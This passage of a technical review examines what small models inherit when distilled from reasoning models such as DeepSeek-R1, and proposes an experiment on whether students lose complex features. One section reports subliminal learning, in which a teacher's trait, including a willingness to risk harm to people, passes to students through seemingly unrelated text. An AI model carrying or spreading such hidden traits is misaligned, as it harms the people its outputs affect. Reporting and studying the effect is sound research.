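The standard example is DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, along with six students of 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, credit DeepSeek with showing how much small models can gain from training on a reasoning model's output. The procedure has three steps:

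1. The teacher writes solutions to a large set of questions.
2. Engineers usually discard the solutions with wrong final answers.
3. The student trains on the rest as on any other text, which makes each token more likely given the question and the tokens before it.

The trace contains only the token the teacher chose at each point, even if it gave "Wait" a probability of 51% and "So" 49%.

DeepSeek made its students by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, which had already learned most of their features in earlier training. We therefore have to ask what the fine-tuning added.

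Distilling reasoning can take little training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 of R1's reasoning traces. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 5 correct answers to 17. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them, worked about as well while training fewer than 5% as many parameters. Such a quick improvement suggests that the student mainly learned to make better use of features it already had.

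### What it would mean to inherit the reasoning

A reasoning model computes through its layers to choose each token, and it also writes out steps in its trace. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers, with the text so far as input, so the model can spread a computation that would not fit into one pass over many tokens. For example, it could check the brackets in "(()())" by writing the number still open after each symbol: 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, where each number is a simple update of the one before. A student that works this way can give the right answer without having the feature its teacher computes over many layers.

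A student could therefore inherit its teacher's reasoning in three senses:

- the student writes similar text;
- its written steps do the same work, so that altering them alters the answer;
- it uses similar internal computations to choose each step.

Suppose a teacher writes "Wait, that can't be right" when its activations indicate a mistake in the previous line. One student may have learned to detect mistakes too, while another may write the phrase every few lines because the teacher's traces contain it about that often. Their texts could look equally careful. Researchers could tell them apart by inserting errors into half-finished traces and checking whether each student writes the phrase more often after an error.

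### Effort per problem

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether students spend their effort on the same problems as their teacher. They gave the same set of problems, from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgements about causes, to R1, its six students and six baselines, which were ordinary chat models of the same sizes and families as the students. They measured effort by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, or in the whole answer for the baselines. An earlier study had recorded how long people took on each problem.

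One correlation is between the logarithm of a model's effort and the logarithm of people's response times. The other is between the model's effort and R1's, after standardizing effort within each type of problem to remove overall differences between types such as arithmetic and logic.

| Models | Correlation with people's times | Correlation with R1's effort |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | – |
| R1's students (average) | 0.34 | 0.32 |
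| Baselines (average) | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Hu and colleagues compare the students to a man in a Chinese saying who copied how people walked in Handan and forgot his own way of walking. The second column of correlations matters more here, because a student could inherit its teacher's reasoning without resembling people. Distillation did not bring the students' pattern of effort closer to R1's. Their correlation with R1 fell from 0.39 to 0.32, but the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

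The low correlation is evidence against close imitation of the teacher's decisions about when to think longer, but it could have other causes. Hu and colleagues ran each model once per problem, always choosing the most likely token. A small difference early in a trace can make it much longer, and such accidental variation lowers correlations. If the teacher's and student's typical trace lengths for each problem correlated at 0.64, but half the variance in each model's measured lengths were accidental, the measured correlation would be 0.32. Running R1 several times per problem with some randomness would show how well its trace lengths correlate across its own runs, which is the most one could expect from a student.

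The problems that are hard for a small student should also differ from those that are hard for its teacher. R1's smallest student answered 64% of the relational problems correctly, while R1 answered 94%. If the student had learned to reason longer on harder problems, the length of its reasoning would depend on which problems are hard for it, not on which are hard for R1.

Another weakness is that the baselines may not be the weights DeepSeek started from, so the comparison doesn't strictly show what the students lost. Hu and colleagues chose versions already trained to follow instructions so that any difference would come from the traces.

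Hu and colleagues propose that the students just lengthen their baselines' answers. They report that a student uses about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as its baseline, regardless of the problem's complexity. This ratio may hold on average, but it can't hold for each problem. Multiplying every length by 2.44 would add the same constant to its logarithm and leave the correlations unchanged, so the students would have kept the baselines' 0.53. They must have changed how they distribute tokens across problems. This change did not prevent them from solving more problems, as their accuracy averaged 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the baselines.

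### Training on damaged traces

Researchers can also test what students learn from traces by damaging the traces before training. Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on various altered versions of 4,618 correct mathematics traces from a different teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
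| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

They conclude that the structure of the traces matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The claim about structure is well supported, but the claim about content is too strong, because replacing 70% of the digits removes less information than it seems to. Each replacement is a random digit from 0 to 9, so a digit stays correct 37% of the time (30% are not replaced, and 7% are replaced with the same digit), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. When every digit is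 random, no digit is more likely than another, and the student's score drops sharply.

The student could also do arithmetic before this training, so it didn't need to learn it from the traces. A trace with a wrong final answer can still be mostly correct, since one slip near the end is enough to make the answer wrong. The tests are also small, and most of the difference between training on correct and wrong traces comes from three problems on AIME 2024, where the score fell from 12 of 30 to 9.

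The shuffled traces are more informative because they match the correct ones in words, style and length, yet the student gained nothing from them. If distillation taught only style, shuffling should have done little harm. A student apparently needs examples in which each step follows from earlier ones.

In a milder version of the deletion experiment, the student trained on traces with 67% of their steps deleted. It then used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5, slightly below its score before training. A student can therefore imitate the style of a reasoning model without reasoning any better. The students trained on intact traces must have learned something more, but these experiments only measure accuracy and can't identify what changed inside them.

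### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the student

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of individual sentences in a distilled model's answers. They had the distilled model answer new questions, then calculated how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They defined a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long sentences wouldn't automatically score lower. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their product is 0.216 and the sentence's probability is the cube root of that, 0.6.

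Liu and colleagues sort the sentences into four types:

| Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Shared | Similar in all three models |
| Teacher | Clearly higher in the teacher than in the original student |
| Student | Clearly higher in the original student than in the teacher |
| Boosted | Similar in the teacher and the original student, but different (usually higher) after distillation |

Suppose the teacher assigns a sentence a probability of 0.6, the original student assigns it 0.2 and the distilled student assigns it 0.7. It counts as a teacher sentence because the original student would have been unlikely to generate it.

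The researchers applied the method to three distilled models, including the 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up, on average, over 70% of the output. Teacher sentences were most common early in the output, where the models analysed the question and planned, and were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Boosted sentences were less consistently useful, and in the two models distilled from R1 they were more common in incorrect answers.

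The students therefore didn't return to their old way of writing on new questions. But a stock phrase such as "Wait, let me check" can count as a teacher sentence whether or not a real check follows. Teacher sentences could also be linked with correct answers simply because a stronger model tends to give higher probabilities to the sentences of a correct solution. Those sentences would often count as the teacher's even if the student had produced the solution by its own method.

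Liu and colleagues then used the method to choose training data. For each question, they had several traces from the same teacher and trained on the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average scores by about 2 points compared with random choice. In one setting, the score rose from 56.2 to 58.7, but choosing the longest trace instead raised it to 57.9. Most of the gain there may therefore have come from using longer traces, which contain more sentences of every type.

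### Students that write code

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the actions of coding agents, which are language models that search files, edit code and run tests. The student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on runs of its teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures (patterns in how an agent uses its tools) in successful runs and 19.3% in failed runs. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed.

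The gap is too small to support this. Successful runs share 20.4% of the teacher's signatures, and failed runs share 19.3%. The analysis covers 284 teacher runs and 498 student runs, but Oderinwale doesn't estimate how much the figures would vary by chance. The student also probably succeeded more often on easy tasks, where most agents might take similar actions.

A broader comparison, of how often two agents take each action, gives better evidence that habits transfer. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no actions in common), the student and its teacher differed by 0.25, while models from the same family but different generations differed by 0.52. The comparison lacks a control, the Qwen model before fine-tuning running in the same software, so we don't know how much of the resemblance came from distillation. Even a close match would show only that the agents take similar actions, since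 two agents can open the same file for different reasons.

### When a stronger teacher is worse

A student can also fail to learn from correct traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion weights don't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers, which is another case of the capacity gap. Mixing long traces with short ones, or traces from a large teacher with traces from a smaller one, worked better than either kind alone.

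Small students sometimes gain from a very strong teacher. In Hu and colleagues' tests, R1's 1.5-billion-weight student averaged 77.7%, compared with 69.3% for its baseline, but the problems were much easier than competition mathematics.

One possible reason for the gap is that the teacher's written steps are too large for a small model. A large model may go straight from "x² − 5x + 6 = 0" to "x = 2 or x = 3" because it can find the factors in a single pass. A small model might need to write the factors down first, but the trace leaves out that step. It would have to memorise the result or learn a computation that may not fit into its layers.

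*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that could detect such obstacles before training. It measures prefix recovery, which is how often a student can finish a solution that the teacher began. The student gets the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and writes four continuations from each point. If one continuation reaches the right answer from the 25% point, two from the 50% point and all four from the 75% point, recovery is 7 out of 12, or 58%.

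The researchers used the same 1,000 solutions for three sizes of Qwen3 model. They also divided the solutions into those the smallest model usually finished and those it often failed to finish.

| Student | All solutions | Easier for the smallest model | Harder for the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

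Larger students can continue more of the teacher's solutions, and most of their advantage is on the harder ones. Part of the improvement in the last column may be a selection effect. Some solutions were probably placed in the harder group because the smallest model did badly by chance in its 12 attempts, and these would look easier in any new test. This selection doesn't affect the rise in the overall average.

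High recovery doesn't prove that a student can follow the teacher's approach, because the student may be able to solve the problem by itself. The researchers could predict 60% of the variation in recovery from the solution's length and how readily the student already recognised the answer. Comparing recovery with the student's success when it sees none of the solution would show how much the teacher's text helps. The test also comes before distillation, so it measures what a student is ready to learn from rather than what it has learned.

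Li and colleagues also tested whether students gain from training on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On competition problems, the smallest student's score rose by 4.3 points and a student with 1.7 billion weights gained 2.6, but students with 4 and 8 billion weights gained nothing. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger students being better able to use correct solutions. However, they trained all the weights of the two smaller students and only LoRA corrections for the two larger ones, so the training method could explain some of the difference.

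### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher's text can carry information that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers and removed any text that wasn't a number. A student trained on the lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA correction and on the prompt, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

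Most controlled evidence for such transfer comes from teachers and students that started from the same or closely matched weights. *Imprinting* therefore tested students from other model families. It used one teacher trained to accept a risk of harm to people when this served its task, and another trained to avoid that risk. Both teachers then answered ordinary science questions. A Granite student avoided harm in 28% of test scenarios after learning from the first teacher's correct answers, and in 52% after learning from the second's. Excluding the tokens on which the teachers would have differed, about 2% of the total, shrank the gap from 23 points to 10. A second pair of teachers had weaker effects.

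Students can therefore acquire a tendency through its slight effects on the teacher's word choice. But these students could already name animals and weigh risks, so the transfer shows that they changed how they use existing features, not that they gained new complex ones.

### Attention to key sentences

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, compared which parts of a trace a teacher and its student attend to. Some attention heads spread their attention over a whole trace, while others repeatedly attend to a few sentences, often from much earlier. Hartman and colleagues used the second kind to score each sentence by how much attention later parts of the trace give it. The highest-scoring sentences, called thought anchors, often set out a plan or cast doubt on an earlier step.

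Their teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that had been distilled from R1, and their student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The researchers ran both models on 128 of the teacher's traces. They compared the models' rankings of the sentences and calculated the overlap between their top-five lists, which is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Student | MATH: rank correlation | MATH: top-five overlap | MMLU: rank correlation | MMLU: top-five overlap |
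|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After distillation | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors. Agreement between the two models rose on both sets of questions, but most of it was there before distillation, probably because, for any language model, some sentences are more relevant than others to what follows. On MATH, the overlap rose from about 2.5 shared sentences out of five to about 2.9.

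The comparison also needs a student trained on similar traces from a different teacher. If that student's agreement with the original teacher rose just as much, the cause would be practice with this kind of text rather than anything specific to the teacher. The models were also reading finished traces, so the result doesn't show that the student relies on the same sentences when it writes its own traces.

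Hartman and colleagues found that students learn less from traces without these sentences, which fits the deletion experiments described above. This shows that the sentences are useful in training text, but it doesn't show that the student processes them like its teacher.

### Features that appear after distillation

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for features that distillation creates. They used a sparse crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a single strength for a given token but a separate direction in each model. If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other should shrink towards zero. For directions d_base and d_student, the score is

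s = ‖d_student‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_student‖)

A score of 0.5 means both models have the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to the student. A feature whose direction has length 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the student scores 0.9.

Baek and Tegmark compared R1's Qwen students, which have 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, with the models they started from. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from halfway through each pair of models, using 200 million tokens of R1's traces and 200 million of general text. Most features scored near 0.5, meaning they were about equally strong in both models, so the students kept much of their earlier representation. Some of the features that were strongest in the students were active when the model questioned its reasoning or verified a calculation. The largest student seemed to have the most features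 of its own.

They then tested whether the students use these features. For words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", they zeroed the features that were often active on the word and scored above 0.5. The word's logit fell sharply in the student but barely changed in the base model. Some of this contrast follows from selecting features with high scores. At a score of 0.9, a feature's direction is nine times as long in the student as in the base model, so removing it changes the student's activations nine times as much.

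Steering gives clearer evidence. In one example, Baek and Tegmark added a single feature's direction to a student's activations and asked it "What is 5-1?". The student reasoned at great length and checked its answer several times. Adding a different direction made it reach conclusions sooner and check less. Baek and Tegmark could not make the base model correct itself more often with the same method. These directions therefore help control how long the student reasons, although a few examples don't show whether the extra checks catch real errors.

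The crosscoder may also make the features look newer than they are. Its training penalises the length of a feature's direction in each model, so it can shrink that direction to almost nothing in a model where the feature is present but weak. In that case, distillation might have strengthened an existing feature, which would fit the small amount of training that Li, Cao and colleagues needed.

More importantly, Baek and Tegmark never examined R1's activations. They show that distillation changed the students, but the students' new features could be quite unlike the features that control when R1 checks its work. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies the same tool to R1's 8-billion-weight Llama student, but it also compares the student with the base model rather than with R1.

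### Which tests look inside the student

| Test | What researchers examine | Compared with the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per problem | Length of the text | Yes |
| Damaged traces | Accuracy after training | No |
| Sentence tracing | Probability of each sentence | Yes |
| Coding agents | Sequence of actions | Yes |
| Prefix recovery | Answers before distillation | No |
| Thought anchors | Attention while reading | Yes |
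| Crosscoder | Activations, and the effects of changing them | No |

Only the last two tests examine the student's internals. The attention study compares the student's attention with its teacher's but doesn't test whether the student depends on it. The crosscoder study tests what the student depends on but doesn't include the teacher. Similar attention alone doesn't show that the student learned the teacher's reasoning, since DistilGPT2 kept attention heads much like its teacher's in a circuit that no longer worked.

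None of the seven tests measures how many layers a feature takes to compute, either. A distilled model that writes longer traces may need fewer features that take many layers to compute than its teacher does, so its higher scores on difficult problems are weak evidence that it has such features.

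## An experiment that would measure the loss of complex features

Researchers have scored the complexity of features in large networks and counted how many features survive in small ones, but no one appears to have done both for the same features. Existing tools are enough to do it. The six-step design below is this reference's own untested proposal. It would show whether a small network loses complex features more often than simple ones of equal importance, and whether distillation reduces or increases that loss.

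### Scoring the teacher's features

The ResNet50 that Fel and colleagues studied would be a good teacher, because they have already given 10,000 of its features a layer-wise complexity score K, which is high when a feature becomes readable only late in the network. Step 1 repeats this scoring with standardized features, so that a small variance alone can't raise K.

The experiment needs two students, one with fewer layers than the teacher and one with the same number of layers but fewer channels. The shallow student may lose complex features because it has too few layers to compute them. Any selective loss in the narrow student must have another cause. Pruned and quantized copies of the teacher can go through the same steps.

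### Reading the features from the small network

In step 2, researchers show the same photographs to both networks. For each teacher feature, they fit a linear probe that predicts its strength from the small network's activations in the layer before the output. R² is the fraction of the variation that the probe predicts on new photographs, and

retention = R²_small / R²_teacher

The division is necessary because even a probe on the teacher's own activations may not recover the dictionary's values perfectly. If that probe reaches 0.90 for whiskers and the probe on the student reaches 0.54, the student's retention is 0.60.

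A narrow last layer can lower retention by itself. The teacher's last layer has 2,048 channels, while a ResNet-18's has 512. If the teacher's activations varied equally in 2,048 independent directions, linear probes on 512 numbers could recover at most a quarter of the variation on average. Researchers can find out how much of the loss is due to the narrower layer by reducing the teacher's activations to their first 512 principal components and probing those.

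### Comparing features of equal importance

Complex features in this classifier tend to contribute less to its output, which is a serious confounder because a student might lose them for being weak rather than complex. Duan predicted which features survive 6-bit rounding from four statistics: how rarely a feature is active, its average strength, its peak strength, and the ratio of peak to average. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma, without using any measure of complexity. Features also vary widely in importance. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that a model could drop 25,000 of the features in a dictionary for Pythia-410M with little harm.

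Step 3 therefore pairs each complex feature with a simple one that has about the same importance, firing rate (the share of inputs on which it is active) and original variance. A whisker feature might pair with a watermark feature. A regression over all the features serves the same purpose:

retention = a + b·K + c·importance + d·firing rate + e·variance

If b is clearly negative, complex features survive less well than their other properties predict.

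Some dictionary entries may reflect accidents of one teacher's training, which would still bias the results. Such an entry is readable in the layer it came from but hardly anywhere else, so its K is high and its retention in every other network is low. These entries would make complexity appear to cause the loss.

### The comparison networks

Step 4 deals with this bias by repeating the measurement on three more networks. A second teacher, with the same design but a different random start, shows how much two equally capable networks have in common. The control network shows the effect of size without distillation.

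The third is an untrained network, which shows how much a probe can read from a network that has learned nothing. This can be a lot, because random layers preserve much of their input. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which uses nuclear physics data, linear probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier.

The following retention scores are invented, for matched groups of simple and complex features.

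| Network | Simple features | Complex features |
|---|---|---|
| Second teacher | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Student | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Control network | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Untrained network | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The student has lost much of the complex part, since it retains 0.60 compared with 0.85 for a second teacher. Training the small network without distillation retains even less, 0.40. In this example, the small size caused a selective loss, and distillation reduced that loss.

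Distillation closed a slightly smaller share of the gap between the control and the second teacher on complex features (0.20 of 0.45, or 44%) than on simple ones (0.02 of 0.04, or half). Its larger absolute gain on complex features therefore doesn't mean that it favours them.

Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The student retains fewer complex features than matched simple ones, and the second teacher shows a much smaller difference | Selective loss of complex features |
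| The difference disappears after matching | The student loses weak or rare features, whatever their complexity |
| The second teacher also retains complex features at about 0.60 | The missing features are peculiar to one teacher |
| The student retains fewer complex features than the control | Distillation itself does harm |
| Only the shallow student loses complex features | The student has too few layers |

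Researchers would need several networks of each kind, perhaps ten. The 10,000 features come from one dictionary and overlap in content, so treating them as independent measurements would make the results look far more certain than they are.

### Testing use and method

Step 5 removes each retained feature from the small network and measures how far the logits move. Deleting the one direction that a probe found is not enough to remove a feature. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained new probes after such deletions, and in nearly every case they were as accurate as the original probes. For example, if two activations both hold the number of open brackets, a probe may rely on only one of them, so deleting the probe's direction leaves the number in the other.

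Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting random directions can also do damage, so Jiang compares the results with those from deleting the same number at random. Two pretrained language models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the information was completely removed, but less than 3% after random deletions. Deleting a variable did the most damage at a different layer from the one where it was most readable, so step 5 should cover several layers.

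In an image classifier, deleting everything that predicts whiskers would also delete much of the network's information about cats, because whiskers help to predict that a photograph shows a cat, and vice versa. To avoid this, the probes should predict only differences among photographs of the same class, such as how visible the whiskers are on different cats.

Step 6 probes each layer of the small network to find features that it now computes in fewer layers. The K scores of two networks aren't directly comparable, so it is better to count the nonlinear layers before a feature reaches, say, 90% of its final readability. If the whisker feature reaches that threshold at layer 40 in the teacher and layer 12 in the student, the student may have found a shorter computation, or it may rely on something that usually accompanies whiskers. Testing the student on photographs with the whiskers edited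 out would distinguish these two explanations.

### How probes can mislead

A low retention score doesn't prove that a feature is gone. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) cites evidence of circular and helical structures in transformers, which no single direction can capture. If a model placed the hours of the day around a circle, for example, no weighted sum could recover every hour correctly, because 23 and 0 would be neighbours. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

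Researchers could add a small nonlinear probe to catch such cases, but a probe with enough capacity can compute the feature on its own. It could detect whiskers from the raw pixels, so every network would appear to retain the whisker feature.

The usual safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe learns random labels. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 30 points. This works for words because a word in the test text has usually occurred in the training text too, and a strong probe can memorise its random label. But no probe can predict the random labels of new photographs, so even a very powerful one could have high selectivity. For images, it is better to train the same probe on raw pixels and on the untrained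 network. If it finds whiskers there too, the probe is computing the feature itself.

### How dictionaries can mislead

The experiment can't detect the loss of a feature that the dictionary missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent, and the best found 43%. Rare complex features could therefore be missing from step 1.

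A poor dictionary can still produce features that look meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues kept key parts of some language-model autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar problem when the model itself is random. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that a dictionary's directions normally stay near their starting values, which strengthens the suspicion that shared seeds inflated the survival rates in Borobia and colleagues' pruning study.

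Training several dictionaries and keeping only the features that reappear would make the list more reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. But rare features reappear less often, so this filter would also remove some features that the experiment should include.

A dictionary can also split one feature into several entries or merge several into one, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes. If simple features split more often than complex ones, they would count too heavily in the average. Repeating the analysis with clusters of similar features would show whether this matters. A different kind of dictionary is also worth trying. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two dictionaries can rebuild activations equally well, with equally few active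 entries, and still preserve different linearly readable information.

Researchers could avoid using the dictionary by planting features in the training images. They could add a coloured border to some images and four small marks to others. The correct label would depend on the border's colour in the first group, and on whether an odd number of the marks are black in the second. Researchers would then know both features in advance, could make them equally frequent, and could check that the teacher had learned them. Because such features are artificial, this test should supplement the main experiment.

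### Scores that depend on the teacher

The score K reflects how one teacher computes a feature, which may not be the shortest way. A transformer can compare distant parts of an image in a single layer, so it might detect a long, thin shape in fewer layers than a ResNet. If the two designs rank features very differently, K mostly measures how late a feature appears in a particular teacher. The main comparison should use features that score similarly in both designs.

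A more direct check is to train networks of increasing depth to predict one feature from the image. This would adapt Ren and colleagues' complexity order to single features. The shallowest network that succeeds gives only an upper limit on the depth the feature requires, because a shallower network may fail to learn a feature that it could compute.

### Changes for language models

With language models, both networks must process the same text. A student that generates its own text could spread a computation over many written steps and so appear to lack a feature it no longer needs. The probes must cover earlier tokens as well as the current one. A student that starts from pretrained weights needs a control that starts from the same weights.

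For compressed models, Duan already recorded the survival of each feature in a fixed dictionary, so researchers could score the same features for complexity and add that score, K, to the survival prediction. They would need new probes only on the original models. If K improved the prediction, complexity would help predict survival beyond what strength and frequency already predict. The result would also be relevant to the suggestion in *Saying, Not Knowing* that quantization first harms whatever depends on many slightly blurred features at once.

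The closest study of distilled models is *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. The researchers paired R1's 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student with three teachers, and used one shared crosscoder to describe the teacher and the student before and after distillation. In each case, over 98% of the student's frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly their own, and the student's share of these features did not grow. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student acquired no new features and only adjusted its use of those it already shared with the teacher.

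Distillation may still be able to pass on complex features despite this result. With one of the two larger teachers, training barely changed the student's predictions, so there was little for a crosscoder to find. That teacher was another of R1's students, which may explain why it had few features of its own. Yu and colleagues also examined only one middle layer in each model and did not score features for complexity.

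Step 2 would need a different way of reading features, because their crosscoder takes the teacher's activations as input along with the student's. The teacher's contribution cancels out when researchers compare two versions of the student. But a strong activation in the teacher could make a feature appear active in a student that lacks it, so measuring retention requires a probe that takes only the student's activations as input.

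Step 5 could borrow a control from their study. In another experiment, they trained a student on its teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation and recorded how this warm-up changed each feature. Adding those changes to a student that had skipped the warm-up raised its average score on three mathematics competitions from 18.6% to 21.3%. As a control, they assigned the same changes to the wrong features, which gave 15.9%. The gain therefore depended on which features changed, not just on how large the changes were.

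Researchers should compare when features are active as well as their directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a small experiment in which one layer learned to imitate another of the same size. Many of the student's neurons affected later activations exactly as their counterparts in the teacher did, but matched them less well in which inputs they responded to. Comparing only output directions would have counted these neurons as perfect copies. Step 2 would detect the difference because it compares the strength of each feature on the same inputs.
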